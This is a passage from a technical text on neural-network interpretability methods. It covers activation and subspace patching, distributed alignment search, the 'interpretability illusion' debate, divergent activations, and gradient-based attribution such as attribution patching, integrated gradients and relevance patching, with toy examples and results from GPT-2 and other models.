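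Effects add up in many of the artificial transformers that researchers use to test their methods. Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found essentially no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. A method could therefore pass a test on these models even if it can't handle the interactions in real networks.

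In real models, the head rankings from noising and denoising differ far more for some tasks and types of corruption than for others. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, where the corrupted prompt differs by one word. The correlation was 0.60 on a gender bias task and 0.51 on a task in which the model completes a range of years, such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17", with a later date. On the last task, it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. On the indirect object task with unrelated names, it was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. At correlations this low, a head's rank by one method gives almost no information about its rank by the other.

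Denoising and noising measure the effect of the same component against different backgrounds. The denoising effect is called "pure", but it is no truer than the noising effect. If we swap the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the noising effect becomes the pure one, apart from its sign, and INT stays the same.

### Name movers, backups and the heads they depend on

Vaidvanathan and colleagues returned to the indirect object task, where the roles of many heads were already known, to find out whether the interaction corresponds to anything a head does. They used the same 1,000 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small as before, with three unrelated names in each corrupted sentence. The table gives average effects on the logit difference for six heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

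| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

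L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, but almost all of it disappears when the rest of the network is clean, and its rank falls to twelfth. L9H6, the other name mover in the table, falls from second to 142nd and appears to work against the right answer. A researcher who used only noising could easily leave it out of the circuit.

The same thing happens to some of the backup heads. Wang and colleagues identified eight of them and described four as behaving like name movers. Those four rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

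Ranking by pure effect instead would recover these heads but miss others. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads make up nine of the circuit's 26 heads, and all nine rank in the top 26 by noising. Only one of the nine, the induction head L5H5, ranks in the top 26 by pure effect, at 19th. L8H6, the S-inhibition head that ranks first by noising, drops to 133rd.

The heads lost this way help the network identify a repeated name and turn attention away from it. The corrupted sentence repeats no name and contains neither "Mary" nor "John". If an experimenter restores only L8H6, the name movers may change which names they attend to, but they cannot copy "Mary" from a sentence that doesn't contain it. L8H6's signal has its usual effect only with the rest of the clean sentence, just as A's effect depends on B when the output is the minimum of the two.

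The negative name movers don't fit the AND and OR gates as neatly. They lower the logit difference against either background, though L10H7 lowers it less when the rest of the network is clean. Its interaction is positive, like that of the duplicate token head L3H0, but L3H0 raises the logit difference.

### Disabling several heads at once

Researchers usually rank heads one at a time and then test a whole group, but heads can interact, so the group result can be surprising. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with corrupted values, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Corrupting all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

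The other 118 heads explain this. When they alone are corrupted, the logit difference falls by 1.44, so with the circuit intact they push towards the right name. If the two effects added up, corrupting everything would reduce the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual drop is about 2.5 smaller. When the circuit is already corrupted, corrupting the other heads *raises* the logit difference by 1.08, because in that state they push towards the wrong name. These heads therefore help with the task only when the circuit is working.

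Tests on smaller groups can show which heads depend on which. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head, disabling either head made the other matter less, as expected if the signal passes from one to the other. Disabling L8H6 also halved the harmful effect of each negative name mover. Without the S-inhibition signal, these heads presumably attend less to "Mary" and so lower its logit less.

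The backup heads responded in different ways when the experimenters disabled the name movers. The effect of L10H2 rose from +0.05 to +0.31, and L11H2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, as backups should. But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, including L10H10, had about the same effect as before. Their negative interaction comes from some other part of the network, so it is not evidence that they stand in for the name movers.

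There is also evidence of partial redundancy in the task about ranges of years. Disabling the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small worsened performance by 0.374, and disabling the one in layer 2 worsened it by 0.517. Disabling both worsened it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891. Each layer evidently makes up for part of what is lost when the other is disabled, so scores for single layers understate how much the two matter together. But each layer still has a clear effect by itself, so this falls short of the full overdetermination that Mueller was looking for.

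### Interaction as information

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat interaction as an error to remove. They draw a comparison with epidemiology, citing a study of a stomach infection in which drinking alcohol raised the risk for younger people and lowered it for older ones. An average over everyone would hide this difference, and no correction to the average would give a single effect of alcohol. Likewise, subtracting the interaction from L8H6's score leaves almost nothing, although the head has a large effect whenever the model reads an ordinary sentence with a repeated name.

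This argument is persuasive about the status of interaction. All four terms in INT are outputs that the network produces under specified conditions, and leaving out two of them only hides how the component's effect varies. Measuring the interaction takes just one extra patched run per component, so researchers who report noising effects could routinely report denoising effects too. A large gap between the two would indicate that the ranking depends on the background.

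It is less clear how much anyone can infer from the number itself. In the indirect object circuit, its sign and size were fairly consistent within groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had already identified those groups by disabling heads in combination. Without that work, a positive interaction could belong to a head that passes on a useful signal or to one that opposes the right answer. A negative one could belong to a backup head or to a head like L10H10, which doesn't respond when the name movers fail. The pure effect helps separate some of these cases, as it does for L3H0 and L10H7. But for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the pure effect varied from prompt to prompt by more than the size of its average.

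Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that measuring INT does not remove the need to test combinations, but they hope it can narrow the search, for example by suggesting which heads to group together. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is manageable, but it would not have been enough to find all the backups. Wang and colleagues found them by disabling all three name movers together, which they knew to try because they already had a hypothesis about what those heads did.

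## How to isolate one feature within an activation

When features change together in every available pair of prompts, a researcher can separate them only by altering part of an activation rather than all of it.

### Swapping along one direction

If a feature is a direction, a researcher can replace the activation's strength in that direction and nothing else. Let w be a direction of length one, h the activation in the current run, and h′ the activation saved from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patch as

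h patched = h + (w · h′ − w · h) w

The two dot products measure the feature's strength in each run. The formula replaces the old strength with the new one and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. For a feature that spans several dimensions, the researcher does the same along several mutually perpendicular directions. The general method is called subspace patching.

The small network with output y = 2m and a number c that does not affect y shows the advantage of isolating one feature over patching a whole activation. Suppose again that the network stores m and c as u = m + c and v = m − c, so that y = u + v. On the current input, m and c are both 1, so the state (u, v) is (2, 0) and y is 2. On the other input, m is −1 and c is 0, so the state is (−1, −1). Swapping the whole state or only u would change both m and c.

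Raising m with c fixed raises u and v equally, so the direction for m is w = (1, 1)/√2.

- The strength is 2/√2 on the current input and −2/√2 on the other, a difference of −4/√2.
- Multiplying this difference by w gives (−2, −2), so the patched state is (0, −2).
- In this state m is −1, c is still 1 and y is −2.

The patch changes m completely but leaves c unchanged, even though the two inputs differ in both. Swapping along (1, −1)/√2 instead changes c to 0 and leaves m at 1 and y at 2.

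### Learning which direction to swap

In a real network nobody knows w beforehand. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it from how the output ought to change. The researchers who developed DAS call activation patching an interchange intervention, because it gives part of the network the value it would have had on another input. The search works like this:

1. The researcher writes a hypothesis as a small program. For the indirect object task, one variable might record whether the repeated name came first or second.
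2. For many pairs of inputs, the researcher works out what the program would output on the first input if that variable had its value from the second.
3. The computer patches the network along a trial direction and compares the network's output with the program's.
4. It adjusts the direction to reduce the error, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researcher tests the result on new pairs. The percentage of outputs that match the program's is the interchange intervention accuracy.

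*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), gives the general form of the swap:

h patched = R⁻¹ [(I − D) R h + D R h′]

R is the learned matrix, often a rotation, that converts the activation to new coordinates. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate that belongs to the variable and a 0 for every other coordinate. I is the identity matrix. The formula takes the variable's coordinates from h′ and the rest from h, then converts the result back to the original coordinates.

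The search needs many pairs because a wrong direction can fit one pair perfectly. In the table, the current input still has m = 1 and c = 1, and the hypothesis is that m alone determines the output.

| Direction of the swap | y when the other input has m = −1, c = 0 | y when the other input has m = 1, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the hypothesis predicts | −2 | 2 |
| (1, 1)/√2, which is m | −2 | 2 |
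| (3, 1)/√10 | −2 | 1.2 |
| u only | −1 | 1 |

The direction (3, 1)/√10 passes on the first pair because the two states differ only along it, so swapping the component along it replaces the entire state. It fails on the second pair, which shows that it does not isolate the feature.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

A patch that produces the predicted answer may also have changed answers that nobody checked. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a benchmark that tests for this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and lists several attributes for each. For example, each of its 3,552 cities has a country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

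Suppose a researcher claims to have found the direction for "continent" in Llama2-7B, the language model that Huang and colleagues studied. The researcher saves the activation from a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and uses the claimed feature from it to replace the same feature in the activations for prompts about Paris.

- **Cause.** The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" rather than "Europe".
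- **Isolation.** The model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" rather than "Japanese".

The cause score is the proportion of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes as intended. The isolation score is the proportion of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score is the mean of the two. A patch that does nothing scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, while one that replaces every attribute of Paris with Tokyo's scores about 1 for cause and 0 for isolation. Both get a final score of about ½, so only a score well above ½ is evidence that a method has separated the target attribute from the others.

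Some attributes may be impossible to separate. A city's country determines its continent, and if the model computes the continent from the country, no patch where the country is represented can change Paris's continent to Asia while leaving its country as France. Huang and colleagues regard such a failure as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

The best method in Huang and colleagues' comparison was a version of DAS that they trained on cause and isolation together. It did best partly because the benchmark scores those same two goals, though they tested it on cities or prompts it had not seen in training. The sparse autoencoder had less direct help, because they chose its features with a linear classifier, which selects features that can be used to decode an attribute, whether or not they affect the answer.

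A later benchmark, *SAEBench* (2025), adapts the same two tests for sparse autoencoders but learns which features to transfer. It encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" as feature strengths, trains a mask of zeros and ones to select which of Tokyo's strengths replace Paris's, and converts the result back into an activation. The score is again the average of cause and isolation.

### Features that respond and features that act

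To intervene on a sparse-autoencoder feature, a researcher converts the activation into feature strengths, changes one of them, and rebuilds the activation. Huang and colleagues warn that the rebuilt activation is only an approximation, so inserting it can alter the output even if the researcher changes no feature. The researcher can remove this error from the comparison by using an unedited reconstruction as the baseline instead of the original activation.

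The researcher still has to choose a feature. The usual way is to read the texts that activate it most strongly and give it a label, but the label then describes what the feature responds to and not what it does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two separately. For each feature they first listed the 20 tokens whose logits its direction would raise most if it fed straight into the final layer, a technique called the logit lens. They then computed two scores:

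- The **input score** is the fraction of the feature's top activating tokens that are also on the list.
- The **output score** measures how much the feature promotes the listed tokens. The researchers ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthened the feature by ten times the highest feature strength in that activation. They took the listed token that then ranked highest, multiplied its probability by a factor that is close to 1 for high ranks, and subtracted the corresponding value without the intervention.

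One feature in layer 8, which responds to the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strengthening it moderately had no useful effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it produced fluent text about a girl with messy hair.

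Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, and those in the last third tended to have the reverse. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

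The output score also predicted how well a feature could steer the model towards a topic. Without selection, the generated texts of up to 20 tokens contained 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Late layers accounted for only part of this increase, because unselected features from late layers averaged about 0.8. The result is a little circular, however, since the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same list of 20 tokens.

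AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent test. The table shows its scores for Gemma-2-9B, including Arad and colleagues' own runs.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the topic in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a method of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
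| Autoencoder features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true compared with the scores AxBench first reported. Compared with their own run without selection, the gain is 1.9 times in layer 20 and 1.2 times in layer 31. Selecting features by output score clearly helps, but a plain request in the prompt still works much better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks and steering methods that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it.

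A feature with a low output score may still matter. The "primary" feature, for example, may help later layers predict "school", a word that isn't in its own list of tokens. A high score shows only what a feature can do when a researcher amplifies it strongly, and the network may never use it that way.

### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues found that a swap can change the output exactly as predicted even along a direction that the network does not use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and computes

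y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is therefore always x, which comes from h₃. The first number, h₁, also carries x but is disconnected, because no later computation uses it. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input.

Let x be 1 in the current run and x′ be 5 in the other run. The states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Direction of the swap | Patched state | y |
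|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes y from 1 to 5, just as swapping the correct direction does. The strength along this direction is 1/√2 in the current run and 5/√2 in the other. Multiplying the difference, 4/√2, by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), which the patch adds to the state. The difference comes entirely from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, but the patch puts half of the change into h₂, which does.

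For any two values x and x′, the patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), so y is (x′ − x) + x = x′. Testing more pairs of inputs would therefore not expose the mistake, although it did for (3, 1)/√10. Swapping h₁ and h₂ together does expose it, because h₂ then gets its natural value of 0.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the indirect object task. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in whether "Mary" or "John" comes first, and used DAS to find the single direction that carries this order. At the last token, they searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the neurons of the layer 8 MLP. Both lie between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name movers, which receive it. The skip connection carries the signal past the MLP, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP.

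Many directions in an MLP's activations can be disconnected. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the learned direction and patched again. For the residual stream, they removed the part that doesn't affect the three name movers' queries.

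| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

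The model showed the same pattern as the toy network. Patching the whole MLP made it slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction within the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of this effect, even though patching that part alone did nothing.

The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and other evidence supports it. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The S-inhibition heads also write to it. Makelov and colleagues therefore still recommend subspace patching, but in the residual stream, where a signal cannot bypass the patch at that position, and with the result checked by other means.

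The researchers expect illusory directions in most MLP layers that a signal bypasses. The layer's neurons receive the signal from the stream, so some disconnected direction will usually vary with it. The MLP's output weights can produce any vector in the stream, so some other direction will usually be able to write the signal. Neither direction requires the layer to have learned anything about the task. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, a search still found an effective direction.

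This also helps explain why ROME, the method for rewriting facts, can succeed in layers that don't seem to store them. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction in the layers they tested, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore create a new route to the output whether or not the layer already stored the fact.

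### The reply and the remaining dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers who developed DAS accept that such directions exist but deny that they are illusory.

Wu and colleagues argue that the removal test also rejects the correct direction. In the toy network, the part of h₃'s direction that affects y is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it with x = 1 and x′ = 5 raises y only to 1.8, one fifth of the way to 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and this vector is shorter. If we rescale it to length one, the patch raises y to 5. Wu and colleagues mention rescaling in a footnote but mistakenly claim it would make the loss worse.

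The example reveals a different weakness in the test. The part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 that affects y also points along (0, 2, 1), so it too passes after rescaling. When the output is a single number, every direction that affects it has the same relevant part up to scale, so the test cannot distinguish the right direction from a wrong one. The MLP in GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers, so the test can be informative there.

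Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Their own search gave about the same figure for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They add that the fall in the logit difference can mislead, because if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. That warning is fair, but the model in this task starts out favouring the right name by about 33 to 1, and halving that logit difference lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that supplies half of the change is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

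The reply is stronger on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. As with the direction (3, 1)/√10, success on one pair may mean only that the swap copies the other input's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the indirect object experiment, because they tested that direction on new names, places and sentence templates.

The disagreement that remains is about what counts as part of the network's computation. If we rotate the toy network's coordinates so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 is one of the axes, the output becomes

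y = x − x + x

The first two terms come from (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, and the third from h₃. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network copies its input in two ways, and that patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 reveals one of them. On this view, the MLP in GPT-2 may contain two position signals that normally cancel.

Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. They find cancelling signals implausible in GPT-2 because strong features would have to cancel almost exactly, and because the same reasoning would imply that nearly every MLP along the way has a hidden role. I find their experiment with random weights the most persuasive. The swap also succeeds with random weights, which cannot contain a position signal built by training, so its success in the original MLP is not evidence that training built one there. The experiment does not prove that the trained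 layer has no such signal, and the dispute also depends on which mappings from activations to variables researchers should allow.

### Activations the network never produces

Even a patch along the correct direction can put a network in a state that no input produces, so this alone is not a reason to reject a patch. In the toy network, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the state (3, 2, 1), and swapping h₃, the correct direction, gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces either state, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal in ordinary runs.

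Grant and colleagues show that interventions often create activations unlike those the network naturally produces, which they call divergent. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this problem entirely. In language models, they measured the distance between natural and altered activations for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a variant of DAS. For all three, the distance was larger than when natural activations were compared with each other.

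A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect what the researcher is making a claim about. In the toy network, adding 4 to h₁ is harmless to a claim about y. If a later layer uses only the sign of a feature, changing the feature's strength from 3 to 1 is also harmless, even if a strength of 1 never occurs alongside the other features' values.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from the natural state is harmless depends on the claim being made. In the toy network, the states (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) both give the same output as the natural state (5, 0, 5), so neither departure affects a claim about y alone. But in (3, 2, 1) the value 5 comes mostly from h₂, which contributes nothing in ordinary runs, so that patch cannot support a claim about which part of the state normally carries x.

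A departure from natural states is misleading if it produces the expected answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three non-negative units is positive. Each class has two natural states, and the researcher tries to turn a B state into an A state by adding the average A state minus the average B state.

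| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch works on both B states, but in case 1 it works only by activating unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who checked only the resulting class would conclude that the added vector carries what makes an input an A.

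Activating a silent unit can also cause problems that don't appear in the original test. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C and a context value that favours it. The patched state in case 1 still gives A when the context value is below 0.75, but gives C when it is above that. No natural state gives C when the value is below 1. The same patch would therefore pass on one set of prompts and fail on another. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they move activations from their natural values.

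They also tested a way to reduce the problem during training. For each swap, they averaged natural activations in which the variables had the values the swap was meant to produce. They then added a penalty to the DAS objective. The penalty grows with both the distance and the angle between the patched activation and this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy.

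On artificial data with ten classes, Grant and colleagues replaced the usual objective with a modified penalty, applied only to the directions that DAS had identified as relevant. This reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with either objective. Directions trained with the modified penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty discourages harmless and misleading divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden route.

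Staying close to natural activations also makes it harder to isolate a feature. In the toy network, the natural state for x′ = 5 is (5, 0, 5). A penalty on distance from this state would favour swapping along (1, 0, 1)/√2, which produces that state exactly. The swap leaves the dormant h₂ at 0, but it changes the irrelevant h₁ along with h₃. Since h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input, showing that y depends on h₃ alone requires creating a state in which they differ, such as (1, 0, 5).

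## What attribution scores measure

Patching and subspace interventions need a new run of the network for every change. A model may have millions of sparse-autoencoder features, far too many to patch one at a time on every prompt. Attribution methods take less computation because they estimate all the effects together, usually from gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes very slightly.

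### Gradients in place of patched runs

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the result of activation patching without running the patched model. Let h be a component's activation on the original prompt, h′ its activation on the other prompt, and g the gradient of the logit difference with respect to h on the original prompt. The estimated change in the logit difference is

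(h′ − h) · g

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) explains that this takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass that computes every gradient at once.

The estimate is exact if the output changes in a straight line as the activation moves from h to h′. A small function shows how badly it can fail otherwise. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Let

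y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

When x is below 1, y equals x, but above that y is saturated and stays at 1. Suppose x is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the other.

- Exact patching lowers x from 2 to 0, and y falls from 1 to 0.
- The gradient at x = 2 is 0, so attribution patching estimates a change of −2 × 0 = 0.
- If we exchange the two prompts, exact patching raises y by 1. The gradient at x = 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates a rise of 2 × 1 = 2.

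The method misses the effect in one direction and doubles it in the other. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change. When x is 2, a very small change to x does not affect y, although a large one does.

Nanda found that attribution patching fails most noticeably in the residual stream. He suggested that this is because activations there are large and go through layer normalisation, a nonlinear step that rescales the activation by its own spread before it enters each component. The estimates are also unreliable for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small.

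### Averaging the slope from a baseline

Integrated gradients, an older method for scoring a network's inputs, deals with saturation by averaging the slope over a range of values. The researcher chooses a baseline input x′ and follows a straight line from it to the actual input x. The score of input i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average of ∂y/∂xᵢ along the line)

In the example, take x = 2 and a baseline of 0. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to y(2) − y(0). In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to y(x) − y(x′), a property called completeness.

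Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how the method divides it. In the earlier example, later layers computed (r + h)², and both r and h rose from 0 to 1. The noising effect of h, measured with r at 1, was 3, and the denoising effect, measured with r at 0, was 1. Integrated gradients gives 2 to h and 2 to r. These scores add up to the full change of 4, but the score for h matches neither effect and doesn't show that the effect of h depends on r.

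The scores also depend on the baseline. With x still at 2:

| Baseline | y at the baseline | Score of x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

All four scores are correct, but each measures a different contrast. The baseline determines what the actual input is compared with, as the corrupted prompt does in patching.

Zero is a common baseline, but using it assumes that a value of zero means the feature is absent. The silent neuron described earlier has output n = 0, and the network's logit difference is 2 − 5n, which can also be written as 7 − 5m, where m = n + 1. With a baseline of zero, the neuron's score is 0 in the first version and −5 in the second. A baseline taken from another prompt avoids this discrepancy. If n is 1 on that prompt, then m is 2, and the score is 5 in both versions.

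*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to apply integrated gradients to hidden activations. One follows a straight line between two hidden states. The other follows a straight line between two inputs, and the network computes the hidden state at each point. A line between hidden states may pass through combinations of activations that no input produces. A line between inputs avoids this, but the blended inputs may be unlike anything in the training data.

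### Relevance that adds up by rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a score at the output, such as a logit, and works backwards. At each step, the method divides a component's relevance among the components that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. The rules are designed to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer.

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to an output of 1. The simplest rule, LRP-0, gives them relevance 3 and −2. The γ-rule emphasises positive contributions by multiplying them by 1 + γ before computing each input's share. If γ is 1, the contributions become 6 and −2, which add up to 4, so the shares are 6/4 and −2/4.

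| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| γ-rule with γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| γ-rule as γ becomes very large | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row conserves the total, but the last row implies that the second input is irrelevant. Removing that input raises the output from 1 to 3, so its effect is −2, as in the first row. We know this from the intervention and couldn't have learned it from the total, which is the same under all of these rules. The total would be the same even if a rule gave all the relevance to a third input that the network multiplies by zero.

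Sometimes conserving the total makes the individual scores worse. Many recent models contain gates, which multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the output is 6, and setting either to zero lowers it by 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12. LRP's half-rule reduces each score to 3 so that they add up to the output, but each score is then only half the effect of removing that number.

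Hitchcock objected to the conserved-quantity theory of causation that a cue ball's charge is conserved but irrelevant to a straight shot. The objection applies even more strongly to relevance scores, because physicists can discover by measurement that charge is conserved, while researchers wrote the attribution rules so that relevance would be. A constant total rules out some accounting errors, such as double counting in a gate, but it does not establish which inputs matter.

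### Comparing the scores with exact patching

Relevance Patching (RelP), introduced by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. The benefit comes mostly from treating some parts of the network as constants. GPT-2, for example, uses a smooth version of ReLU called GELU, which multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. RelP holds Φ(z) at its value on the original prompt, which makes GELU linear in z. It also holds the scale factor in layer normalisation constant.

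We can see the difference by using GELU in the earlier function, so that y = 1 − GELU(1 − x), and again lowering x from 2 to 0.

- Exact patching lowers y by 1.
- The gradient at x = 2 is about −0.08, so attribution patching estimates that y *rises* by 0.17.
- Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so RelP estimates that y falls by 0.32.

RelP's estimate has the right direction here but is only a third of the size of the actual effect. With the original ReLU, the estimate would be zero because the corresponding factor is zero.

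To test RelP on real models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect object task, swapping the two names within each pair. They correlated each method's scores with the effects from exact patching in eight models. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores were exactly proportional to the effects. The table gives the correlations for four of the models, rounded to two decimal places. Each cell lists attribution patching first and RelP second.

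| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception is the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already very accurate. The improvement is largest for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 large, attribution patching's scores for these outputs were useless, while RelP's were good. But the agreement is much weaker in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which is a reason for caution about still larger models.

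A high correlation also leaves some errors undetected. If every score were a third of the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. Even a perfect estimate of exact patching would have the same limitations as exact patching, which ranks the induction heads low when the two prompts differ only by swapped names.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to choose sparse-autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They selected the features on 300 examples and tested them on 100 others. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP's features did about as well as those chosen by integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP needed much less computation.

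### Contributions instead of activations

Melander and colleagues tried to keep features that don't affect the output from filling a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Their method, Contribution Decomposition or CODEC, trains the autoencoder on attribution scores instead of activations. They applied it to ResNet-50, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, as follows:

1. For each of 50,000 images, they took the network's highest logit as the output to explain.
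2. They used integrated gradients with ten steps to compute how much each hidden unit contributed to that logit.
3. They added up the contributions within each channel, a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image.
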